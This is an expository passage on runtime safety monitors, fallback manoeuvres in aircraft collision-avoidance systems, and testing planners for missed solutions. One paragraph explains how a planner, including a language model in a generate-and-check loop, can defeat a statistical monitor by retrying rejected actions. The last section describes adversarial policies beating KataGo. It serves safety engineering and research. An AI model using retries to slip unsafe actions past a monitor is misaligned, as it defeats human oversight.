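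In simulated tests, the planners steered a robot across a grid among moving obstacles or a vehicle around a racetrack. LSS-LRTA* often crashed, even when it could examine 1,000 states per action, while SafeRTS never failed. The published results use a different rule for choosing the next action from the one in the proof, so they are evidence for the rule used in the tests but do not test the theorem.

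In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) measured how hard it is to find fallbacks in a simulated flight task. The aircraft moves faster at higher altitudes, where obstacles fill 5% of the cells, and is safe at the two lowest levels.

| Altitude | States with a fallback | Average steps to safety | States searched to find a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 |
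| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 |

The paper's new framework, RTFS, finishes its search for the goal before it looks for fallbacks, so it doesn't waste time on states the main search would have covered anyway. In one test, a version that spent 10% of its time searching for the goal and used weighted A* with a weight of 1.1 doubled the aircraft's average speed. More time for fallbacks let the aircraft use the higher altitudes.

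The three designs differ mainly in when they do the work:

| | Black-box Simplex | Shield | SafeRTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a safe response | At every step, by a separate program | Before operation | During planning |
| If no fallback is found | Robot follows the stored fallback | Shield forbids the action | Robot chooses another action or waits |
| Main cost | Computing time at every step | Large computation in advance | Less time to search for the goal |

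### Is there a fallback at the start?

The induction needs a checked fallback before the first action. Mehmood and colleagues' robots started at rest, and their aircraft could begin by circling. In Cserna and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, some robots started in positions that weren't known to be safe, so the theorem didn't cover those runs.

Miller and colleagues tested monitors on a car that followed another car. They used a set of states from which the fallback provably works, yet in two of the three versions of the test, at least one conventional monitor let the car come too close. The proof rules this out if the car starts inside that set and the calculations are exact, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The two versions differed from the original in the car's initial position and speed, so the car may have started outside the set.

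### Does the model cover everything that can happen?

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can slide up to half a metre further in every second it moves. Speeding up to 3 metres per second, which the monitor accepted earlier, might then leave only 3.5 metres to the boxes, while stopping could take 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 metres. The monitor would reject this action if its model allowed for sliding. Otherwise it would accept the action, and the robot could hit the boxes.

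The model therefore has to *over-approximate* what can happen by including every possible outcome, even if it also includes some impossible ones. Extra outcomes make the monitor more cautious, but a missing outcome can make it unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions become less reliable as the fallback gets longer, and that a simulation that checks only certain moments can miss a violation between them.

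An action missing from the model may cause unnecessary rejections but not a collision. For example, if the model doesn't contain the door at the start of R3, the monitor never checks whether the robot could retreat through it. But if a forklift can come through the same door into the robot's path and the model omits that event, the monitor may accept an action that has no safe fallback.

### Can the monitor rely on its checks?

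Some monitors use statistical tests, which sometimes accept an unsafe action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated attempts can defeat such a monitor. If each unsafe action has an independent 5% chance of passing and the planner tries another one after each rejection, the chance that one passes is about 40% within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92% within 50. Planners that generate many candidates, such as language models in a generate-and-check loop, routinely retry in this way.

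Wan and colleagues' solution is to bound the probability that the set of all acceptable actions contains even one unsafe action. The number of attempts then doesn't matter. For a whole run, they prove that

chance of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the monitor considers possible, εₜ is the chance that the check itself makes an error at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the design of the fallback. With an ε of 0.01% per step, 1,000 steps add 10 percentage points to the bound. An exact check without random choices has an ε of zero.

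The bound holds for any planner, but only if every action has to pass the monitor. Skipping the check when the planner's reported confidence is high would break this condition.

Poor sensors impose a further limit. Suppose that driving ahead is safe if an aisle is clear and unsafe if a glass panel blocks it. Let β be the chance that the monitor wrongly forbids driving when the aisle is clear, and α the chance that it accepts an unsafe action when the panel is there. Let δ measure how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Wan and colleagues prove that

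α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensors can't detect glass at all, a monitor that allows driving in 90% of clear aisles also allows it in at least 90% of those blocked by glass. To stay safe, the robot has to use actions that are safe whether or not glass is present, or switch to its fallback, unless the designers can rule out glass panels in advance.

### Does the check finish in time?

A late check isn't dangerous in black-box Simplex if the monitor has a time limit, because the robot takes the next action of its stored fallback when the limit expires. If every check is late, the robot follows the fallback to its end and makes no further progress.

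How long a check takes depends heavily on the system. For seven robots with small random disturbances, Mehmood and colleagues' monitor could calculate the possible states in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. Their aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another and the monitor made a new decision every two seconds, the monitor could check only about 7 seconds of flight each time. In Miller and colleagues' tests, a monitor that calculates all possible states took 5 to 11 milliseconds per decision for one car following another, but 876 milliseconds for four aircraft following a leader.

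SafeRTS limits its planning time by counting states, and Cserna and colleagues measured time the same way in their experiments. To guarantee a deadline in seconds, engineers would also need to know the longest time the computer can take per state.

The monitor must also keep working when the planner fails. If both run on the same processor, a planner stuck in an endless loop could delay the monitor's check. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and communication links. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted programs on separate hardware.

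### Is it safe to stop or retreat?

Stopping is a common fallback, but it isn't always safe or possible. Cserna (2019), in *Real-Time Planning for Robots*, notes that a self-driving car must always have a plan to stop, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft can't pause in flight. Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft can fly in circles instead. A real aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so circling gives people time to intervene but isn't safe forever.

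A fallback can also be safe in a simplified model but not in practice. In the test with twelve robots, a sequence counted as permanently safe if it ended with all the robots moving in straight lines that never cross. The robots would never collide on an unlimited floor, but in a warehouse they would soon reach a wall.

The warehouse robot could stop in front of a fire exit or in the path of a forklift that can't brake in time. The check therefore has to cover every relevant hazard, including any that the fallback creates. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that avoids the ground by leaving its permitted airspace.

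### When the search for a fallback misses one

The search for a fallback can be incomplete in the same ways as the search for a plan. Cserna and colleagues distinguish three results: the search may find a path to a safe state, prove that none exists by examining every reachable state, or run out of time. In the last case, the monitor has to reject the action even though it may be safe.

Suppose there is an empty bay beside the main aisle, just before the boxes. At 3 metres per second and 1 metre from the boxes, the robot can't brake in time, but it might be able to turn into the bay. A monitor that considers only braking would reject the action that leads to this state. The robot would lose some time but stay safe.

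Mehmood and colleagues prove that the planner keeps full control under three conditions: every action it proposes has a fallback, the fallback program always finds one, and the monitor accepts every valid fallback. An incomplete search violates the second condition. The safety proof doesn't depend on this condition, so the robot stays safe but may follow its fallback more often than necessary.

A larger choice of fallbacks reduces this problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that switches between several fallback controllers depending on the situation, which gives the untrusted controller more room to act.

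Miller and colleagues instead train a neural network to decide when to switch. When one car followed another, their network left the untrusted controller in charge for 54% to 72% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for a monitor that calculates all possible states. In a test with an obstacle, the network left it in charge for less time than the other monitor did, 49% to 54% compared with 76% to 78%. The network caused no violations in 100 random trials of each scenario, but this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The paper's safety theorem covers only the best possible switching rule, and training doesn't guarantee that the network learns that rule.

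A robot can take a series of safe actions and still end up unable to finish its task, for example because it has too little battery to reach the packing station. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most monitors check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. Its monitor also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

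While the monitor rejects new actions, safety depends on the last fallback it checked. Suppose a pallet falls into the 3 metres that the robot needs to stop. If the model includes falling pallets, the monitor would have accepted the robot's speed only with a fallback that allows for them. Otherwise, the stored fallback may no longer work, even though the monitor checked it a second earlier. Rechecking it every second would reveal the problem, but by then the robot may have no other way to avoid a collision.

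## What do aircraft collision avoidance systems show about short lists of manoeuvres?

A runtime monitor can keep a system safe with a single fallback, but the choice of fallbacks affects how early the monitor has to intervene. Two aircraft systems use deliberately short lists. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has one recovery manoeuvre, which it flies automatically when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to prevent mid-air collisions, chooses from 16 instructions to the pilot.

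### One recovery for the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) reports that the US military lost 23 pilots and 29 fighters between 2000 and 2013 in accidents that Auto GCAS could have prevented. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help one who has passed out in a tight turn. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that such a blackout can incapacitate a person for 28 seconds.

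Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or less at low speeds, until the aircraft has cleared the terrain. It decides when to do this by repeatedly predicting the recovery path from the aircraft's current state and comparing it with a digital terrain map. The pilot keeps control while the predicted path clears the terrain by a safety buffer. Auto GCAS takes over shortly before the recovery would no longer clear the terrain.

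Auto GCAS has three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Non-interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots may switch off a system that disrupts their missions. In flight tests in 1997, pilots triggered recoveries at lower and lower altitudes and rated their anxiety. The results indicated that pilots could perceive a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would work, so Auto GCAS waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain.

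The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights that ended in 2010. Planned tests aren't a random sample of real emergencies, but if they were, the failure rate would be below 0.2% with 95% confidence. In ordinary service, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

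### Why a shorter list means an earlier takeover

For each manoeuvre m on the list, let t(m) be the last moment at which it would still clear the terrain. The system has to take over by

T = the largest t(m) on the list

Adding a manoeuvre can make T later but never earlier. A second manoeuvre may add little for a fighter that climbs steeply, but it can make a large difference for a transport aircraft.

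Suppose a transport aircraft flies at 100 metres per second towards a long ridge. It has to gain 300 metres to clear the ridge and can climb 10 metres per second, so it must start climbing 30 seconds before it gets there. It could also turn away along the valley. In a level turn with a bank angle of 60°, its turning radius is

R = V² / (g · tan 60°) = 100² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 590 metres

A right-angle turn therefore brings the aircraft 590 metres closer to the ridge. If rolling into the turn takes 3 seconds, the aircraft covers another 300 metres, so the turn has to start about 9 seconds before the aircraft would reach the ridge.

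If the pilot plans to turn 15 seconds before the ridge, a system with only the climb on its list takes over 15 seconds before that turn, even though the pilot has the situation under control. This is called a *nuisance activation*. The system can't wait longer because the climb would then fail. If the turn is also on the list, the system can wait until 9 seconds before the ridge, so the pilot turns without interruption. Leaving the turn off the list restricts the pilot but doesn't cause a crash, unless repeated interruptions lead the pilot to switch the system off.

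### Five preset paths and an optimal path

Suplisson compared a list of five preset manoeuvres with a program that calculates a new escape path at every update. In the simulation, a slow, heavy aircraft flew level towards mountains at 210 knots. The five manoeuvres were a climb straight ahead, a climbing turn to either side with a 30° bank, and a level turn to either side with a 60° bank. The system ruled out each path that would hit the terrain and took over to fly the last one left.

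The other program used *optimal control*, which calculates how the bank angle and the load factor should change over time. The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 in steady level flight. The program looked for the path that cleared the terrain with the least effort, defined as

effort = ∫ [ (bank angle / 60°)² + (load factor − 1)² ] dt

For example, holding a 30° bank at a load factor of 2 for 4 seconds takes an effort of (0.25 + 1) × 4 = 5. Suplisson also tested a version of the list in which the optimal path replaced the level left turn.

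| Available paths | Time of takeover in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Five preset paths | 15.0 seconds |
| Four preset paths and the optimal path | 15.5 seconds |
| Optimal control alone | 16.5 seconds |

Because it was limited to five preset paths, the system had to take control 1.5 seconds earlier than optimal control did. At 15.0 seconds, it chose the climbing turn to the right. The optimal path from the same point would have taken only 28% of the effort, so a much gentler manoeuvre was still available to a pilot.

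Adding the optimal path to the list gained only half a second. Suplisson says this is because the optimal path changes at every update and the two programs checked for terrain at different points along it. The result comes from a single scenario, so the delay could be quite different over other terrain. Nobody had yet measured how early a recovery has to be before pilots of heavy aircraft find it a nuisance.

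Optimal control can also miss a path. In a related set of simulations, the system took over when the solver either reported at the next update that the problem was infeasible or stopped after 4,000 iterations. In the second case, a later takeover may have been possible. The solver took 0.15 to 1.1 seconds per path, while the system updated every half second. Suplisson didn't consider the solver ready for real-time use.

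### Flight tests with several paths

Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet, using digital terrain in place of real mountains. Trombetta compared them with the optimal solution and concluded that three paths can be enough if all of them include a climb. A well-chosen short list can therefore provide much of the protection of a longer one. Trombetta also recommended that the system keep checking the terrain during the recovery and adapt the manoeuvre to the aircraft's state at the start. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, continued this work with further flight tests.

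Small aircraft can use short lists too. Suplisson describes a NASA system for small drones that chose from three preset escape manoeuvres. In flight tests in 2013, an onboard smartphone ran the whole program and held a digital terrain map of the United States.

### Guardrails

Auto GCAS either leaves the pilot in control or takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, present a system, Guardrails, that takes control gradually. It also has only one backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

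command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early Guardrails intervenes. If the engineers measure h in seconds and choose β so that λ is 0.5 at a margin of 5 seconds, then λ is 0.25 at 10 seconds and 1 when no margin is left. The backup turn then has full control, and the safety proof relies on this.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits that Guardrails enforced on altitude, position and load factor. The aircraft never crossed the altitude or position limits. The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited only the commanded load factor and the aircraft's response was more complicated than in the model. Fourteen successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%,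 so the safety argument depends mainly on the proof and on the accuracy of the model.

The tests also showed drawbacks of having a single backup manoeuvre. Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest a better backup manoeuvre or a different mixing rule to reduce this distance. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

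### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X issues *advisories*, which tell the pilot how fast to climb or descend, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend". None of them involves a turn. The system can also report that no action is necessary. The advisories are meant to prevent near collisions, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

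The advisories come from a table that engineers compute in advance by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from possible outcomes. The method scores each action in each state by averaging over what might happen next, assuming that the system chooses the best action from then on. Near collisions carry a large penalty, and advisories carry a small one because unnecessary advisories distract pilots. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries and picks the action with the best score.

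For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an advisory. If staying silent carries a 0.05% risk of a near collision, its expected penalty is 0.5 points. Even an advisory that removed all the risk would have a higher penalty, so the system stays silent. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected penalty for silence is 5 points and the system issues the advisory. Such a table can therefore pass over a safer option by design, and it can also do so by mistake if its model of the encounter is inaccurate.

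### Proving where an advisory is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table against a separate proof. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more, which is about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches this rate. If the aircraft starts in level flight and the pilot reacts at once, the lowest path that complies with the advisory gains

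- 4t² feet after t seconds, for about the first 3 seconds
- 25t − 39 feet after that

Every other way of complying takes the aircraft higher. An intruder is therefore in the safe region if it is more than 100 feet below this lowest path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally.

Suppose the intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, and the two aircraft close at 800 feet per second. The climbing aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 5,000 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the intruder has to be more than about 9,000 feet away. The full model is more conservative and also allows for the pilot climbing or descending during the delay.

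Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions. They proved that no near collision can happen as long as ACAS X issues each advisory only in that advisory's safe region and the pilot follows the advisory. The safe region has the same role in this proof as the closed set in an unsolvability certificate. They also proved that a set of explicit formulas describes the same region, so a computer can check a table entry with simple arithmetic, without simulating the rest of the flight.

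### Comparing the regions with the table

The table in version 13 of ACAS X has almost 649 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories. Jeannin and colleagues checked all of them. These are the results for a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds:

| Result | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The table's choice is provably safe, or no advisory is | 633.4 billion | 97.7% |
| The table's choice is not provably safe, but another advisory is | 15.2 billion | 2.3% |

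The 97.7% includes states in which no advisory passes the test, so the share of safe states is lower. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts these states separately, but only among the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force. With a 3-second delay and vertical accelerations of up to g/3 during it, the table's advisory failed the test in 15.0 billion states that had a safe alternative, and another 11.6 billion states had no provably safe advisory. The table's advisory was therefore provably safe in about 86% of the states checked.

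A failed check doesn't always mean danger, because the first check assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore ran a second check that allowed one later correction. The number of states with a better alternative fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

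### Two bad advisories

In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate and closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. ACAS X issues the advisory "do not climb", and the pilot levels off at once. The heights in the table are relative to the aircraft's starting altitude.

| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | Aircraft's height if it keeps climbing | Aircraft's height if it levels off |
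|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 4,000 feet | 1,200 feet | 0 feet | 0 feet |
| 12 seconds | 1,840 feet | 600 feet | 600 feet | 155 feet |
| 22 seconds | 40 feet | 100 feet | 1,100 feet | 155 feet |

Without the advisory, the two aircraft would have passed through the same altitude while they were still 1,840 feet apart. The advisory leads to a near collision unless a later one corrects it. "Maintain climb", which is also on the list, would have been safe in this model, because the aircraft would have been more than 700 feet above the intruder by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally.

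The other case is worse because no later advisory can correct the first. The aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X instructs the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps closing from above. "Do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", followed by a stronger climb, would have prevented the near collision even if the pilot took 5 seconds to react.

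### Changes after the comparison

Jeannin and colleagues traced the "do not climb" error mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would be closest horizontally, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. They had also found this kind of behaviour in their own simulations. The 2016 paper reports that the developers were addressing it in a later revision and that the other failed checks were providing new test cases.

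Jeannin and colleagues also discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself:

- The dynamic programming could give a very bad score to any advisory outside its safe region.
- A monitor could check the final choice and replace it if another advisory is safe.
- ACAS X could adjust the scores during flight, as it already does to avoid the ground.

The monitor has the clearest guarantee, but it adds another component to the system.

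The comparison covers only the entries in the table, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and interpolation can produce an advisory that none of the neighbouring entries recommends. It also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the last assumption from the proofs. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible moves. In their models with vertical manoeuvres, the pilot's aircraft must be capable of at least the acceleration the advisory requires plus the intruder's maximum acceleration. For example, if the advisory requires g/4 and the intruder can accelerate at up to g/8, the pilot's aircraft needs at least 3g/8.

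### Missing options and unchosen options

Auto GCAS and ACAS X need different remedies. A second manoeuvre would let Auto GCAS wait longer in some situations, and checking its existing recovery more carefully would not achieve the same thing. In the two bad cases for ACAS X, a safe advisory was already on the list, but the system didn't choose it. A longer list wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, but a check against the safe regions would have revealed the problem.

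A missing option can still make ACAS X less safe. In some of the 11.6 billion states without a provably safe advisory, the aircraft are too close for any manoeuvre to work. In others, a turn might prevent the near collision, but ACAS X can't order one, and the comparison doesn't show how many such states there are. Auto GCAS avoids the equivalent situation by taking over while its recovery still works, provided that the recovery worked when the pilot switched the system on. It can do this because terrain doesn't move, whereas an intruder can change course after the last moment at which any advisory on ACAS X's list would have worked.

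## How can tests show what a planner misses?

Jeannin and colleagues could compare ACAS X with a separate proof in every state of its table. Most planners have too many possible tasks to check each one, so developers test them on a sample. To measure how often a planner misses safe plans, they need tasks that are known to have one. The *miss rate* is the share of these tasks for which the planner doesn't find a safe plan. If 200 tasks have a known safe plan and the planner finds one for 190 of them, its miss rate is 5%. Any safe plan counts, even if it differs from the known one.

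### Safe plans returned and safe plans missed

A more common test score is the share of returned plans that are safe. A planner can score 100% while missing most of the safe plans. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that turn random numbers into routes. In a task with four obstacles, only 11% of one network's routes avoided them all and reached the destination. The paper's method searches for boxes of input values for which a verification program can prove that every resulting route meets the requirements. Drawing inputs only from these boxes, of which there are at most 20, raises the share of valid routes to 100%.

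The boxes cover only a small part of the possible inputs, so the network may lose many other safe routes. If every box happened to produce routes that pass an obstacle on the left, the network would never produce one that passes on the right, but it would still score 100%.

### How testers know that a safe plan exists

A complete planner can determine whether a safe plan exists, but only when the task is small enough for an exhaustive search. The result holds only within the model.

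Testers can also build a task around a solution. For example, they can start from a state with a known plan and take a few random actions. If every action has an inverse, the new state must have a plan too, because the planner could undo the random actions and then follow the known plan. Tests of AI agents sometimes include a solution too. Each test in *ProbeAgent* (2026) has an environment, an instruction, a program that checks for success, and a reference solution. Tasks with planted solutions can be large because nobody has to search for the answer, but they contain only the kinds of solution their builders thought of.

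People can supply solutions that the model lacks. In the warehouse, a worker who takes R3 through the missing door shows that a route with a collision risk below 0.5% exists. A program that plants solutions using the planner's action list would never create a task that needs this route.

### Testing action policies

*Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, tests policies, which usually choose actions without searching. It defines a *bug* as a state from which another policy could do better, either by reaching the goal when the tested policy fails to or by reaching it at a lower cost. Earlier tests counted every failure, including those that no policy could have avoided.

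The experiments tested neural networks on planning competition domains, using only tasks that each network could solve from the initial state. To generate test states, a program took random walks of up to five actions, starting from the initial state or from a state it had already generated. In some runs, the walks were biased towards states from which the network needed many steps to reach the goal. The table shows results for six of the ten domains.

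| Domain | Competition tasks solved | Avoidable failures, uniform walks | Avoidable failures, biased walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| VisitAll | 21 of 79 | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Floortile | 14 of 20 | 4.1% | 4.6% |

The percentages are shares of all generated states. In Scanalyzer, Blocksworld, Transport and VisitAll, every state has a plan, so these shares are also miss rates. In Floortile, robots can trap themselves by painting the tiles around them, so some states have no plan. The biased walks there produced about 186 states per task. On average, the network solved fewer than two of these, and only eight or nine of the others had a plan. If these averages are representative, the network missed a plan in more than 80% of the solvable states,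 although the table shows only 4.6%.

Confirming a bug can be as hard as planning. Suppose a policy's plan costs 12 and a lower bound proves that no plan costs less than 8. The best plan might still cost 12, so the bound doesn't confirm a bug. Finding a plan that costs 10 would confirm one. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds can confirm a bug only when the upper bound is better than the policy's result. The tester therefore has to find a better plan, or at least prove that one exists.

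### Avoidable accidents

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to safety. A state is a bug if the policy might cause an accident from there but another policy would certainly avoid one. They also look for the *fault*, the decision that takes the system from a state where some policy can guarantee safety to one where none can.

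In the earlier example with the boxes, a robot moving at 3 metres per second and 4 metres from the boxes can still brake in time. If it keeps its speed for another second, it no longer can, so the decision to keep its speed is the fault. The earlier states on the same run are also bugs, because the run ends in an avoidable collision, but the decisions made there may have been harmless.

To find faults, Jain and colleagues first search for runs that end in an accident, then work backwards along each run and check whether a safe policy exists from each state. Their best method classified most states in a fraction of a second. Safety was often easy to prove because a policy that loops forever counts as safe. The method found at least one fault in 86% of the runs. Every run in the sample ended in an accident, and for most benchmarks the researchers deliberately chose unsafe networks, so this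 figure is not a miss rate.

### Making a task easier

A tester can sometimes confirm a bug just by running the policy twice. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses *metamorphic testing*, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output, then checks whether the program's output changes accordingly.

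For policies, the change is a *relaxation*, which makes a state easier. In the paper's Highway game, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road. Removing another car is a relaxation because any decisions that worked before would still work. If the policy gets through with five other cars but crashes after the tester removes one, it has missed a solution. A solution must exist because the policy found one for the harder version.

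Traffic in the game is partly random, so the tester replays the same random events in both versions. A confirmed bug is therefore a failure that another policy could have avoided under those events. The table shows the average number of bugs over eight test runs, each limited to 24 hours.

| Game | Relaxation | Bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | Lower the ground under a landing spacecraft | 59.1 |
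| BipedalWalker | Smooth the ground in front of a walking robot | 13.3 |

In Highway, where the bugs could also be counted exactly, there were 79.8 on average, and the relaxations exposed 89% of them. In LunarLander, at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so counting every crash would have greatly overstated the policy's errors. *Gimitest* (2026) applies the method to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. It found over 100 cases in which the policy coped with one starting angle but failed with another that was closer to upright.

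Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive such comparisons automatically from the planning task. For two states s and t, their program calculates a number D(s, t) with the property

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t)

where h\* is the lowest cost of reaching the goal. Suppose D is 3, so that t is at least 3 cheaper than s, and the policy's plans cost 10 from s and 9 from t. A plan from t then exists with a cost of at most 10 − 3 = 7, so t is a bug. The comparison can work even if t is harder. If D is −2 and the plans cost 10 and 13, some plan from t costs at most 12.

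Eisenhut and colleagues combined all their methods and confirmed bugs in 5.2% (Floortile) to 85.0% (VisitAll) of the test states across nine domains. These bugs include plans that reach the goal but cost more than necessary. The percentages are minimums because the methods confirm only some of the bugs.

Testers can use the same comparisons for planners that search. If a planner solves a task with a corridor blocked but fails when the corridor is open, it has missed a plan. But comparing a planner only with itself can't expose a solution that it misses in every version of the task, such as R3. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) widens the comparison to other policies saved during training, some of which may solve states that the final policy doesn't.

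### Traps in chess

*Monte Carlo tree search* explores many sequences of moves and spends most of its time on those that have done well so far. With unlimited time, a common version called UCT arrives at the correct value of every move. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) tested UCT on chess positions that contained a trap, a move after which the opponent can force a win. The level of a trap is the depth of that forced win. An exhaustive search one move deeper than the trap's level always finds the trap, which gave the researchers a reliable answer to compare with UCT's.

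Shallow traps are common. After 47 moves, counting both players' moves, about 12% of the positions in 200 grandmaster games contained one. The next table shows UCT's ratings in four positions, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The correct rating for every trap move is −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's rating of its preferred move | UCT's rating of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
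| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

With level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT rated a losing move almost as highly as its top choice. More search time didn't reliably help. When the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as the exhaustive search needed, UCT identified the loss at level 3, but at level 5 its rating stayed above −0.15. At level 7, it found the forced win in only some runs. With a level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win.

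These experiments used UCT without a neural network to judge positions. Ramanujan and colleagues thought that such traps were very unlikely in Go, where players win by controlling territory, and that this helped explain UCT's success there.

### Losses of superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search and over 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman, although they lose to human amateurs.

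The most effective attack on the Go program KataGo leads it to form a ring of stones around a group of its opponent's stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. Human players can easily learn to defend against this attack, which is evidence that KataGo is missing good moves.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers trained another version over nine rounds, and in each round an adversary learned to attack before the program learned to defend. They also built a program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but it too lost to ring attacks. The table shows how new adversaries did against the first two defences. It measures search in visits per move, and 64 visits are enough for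 superhuman play.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

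In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

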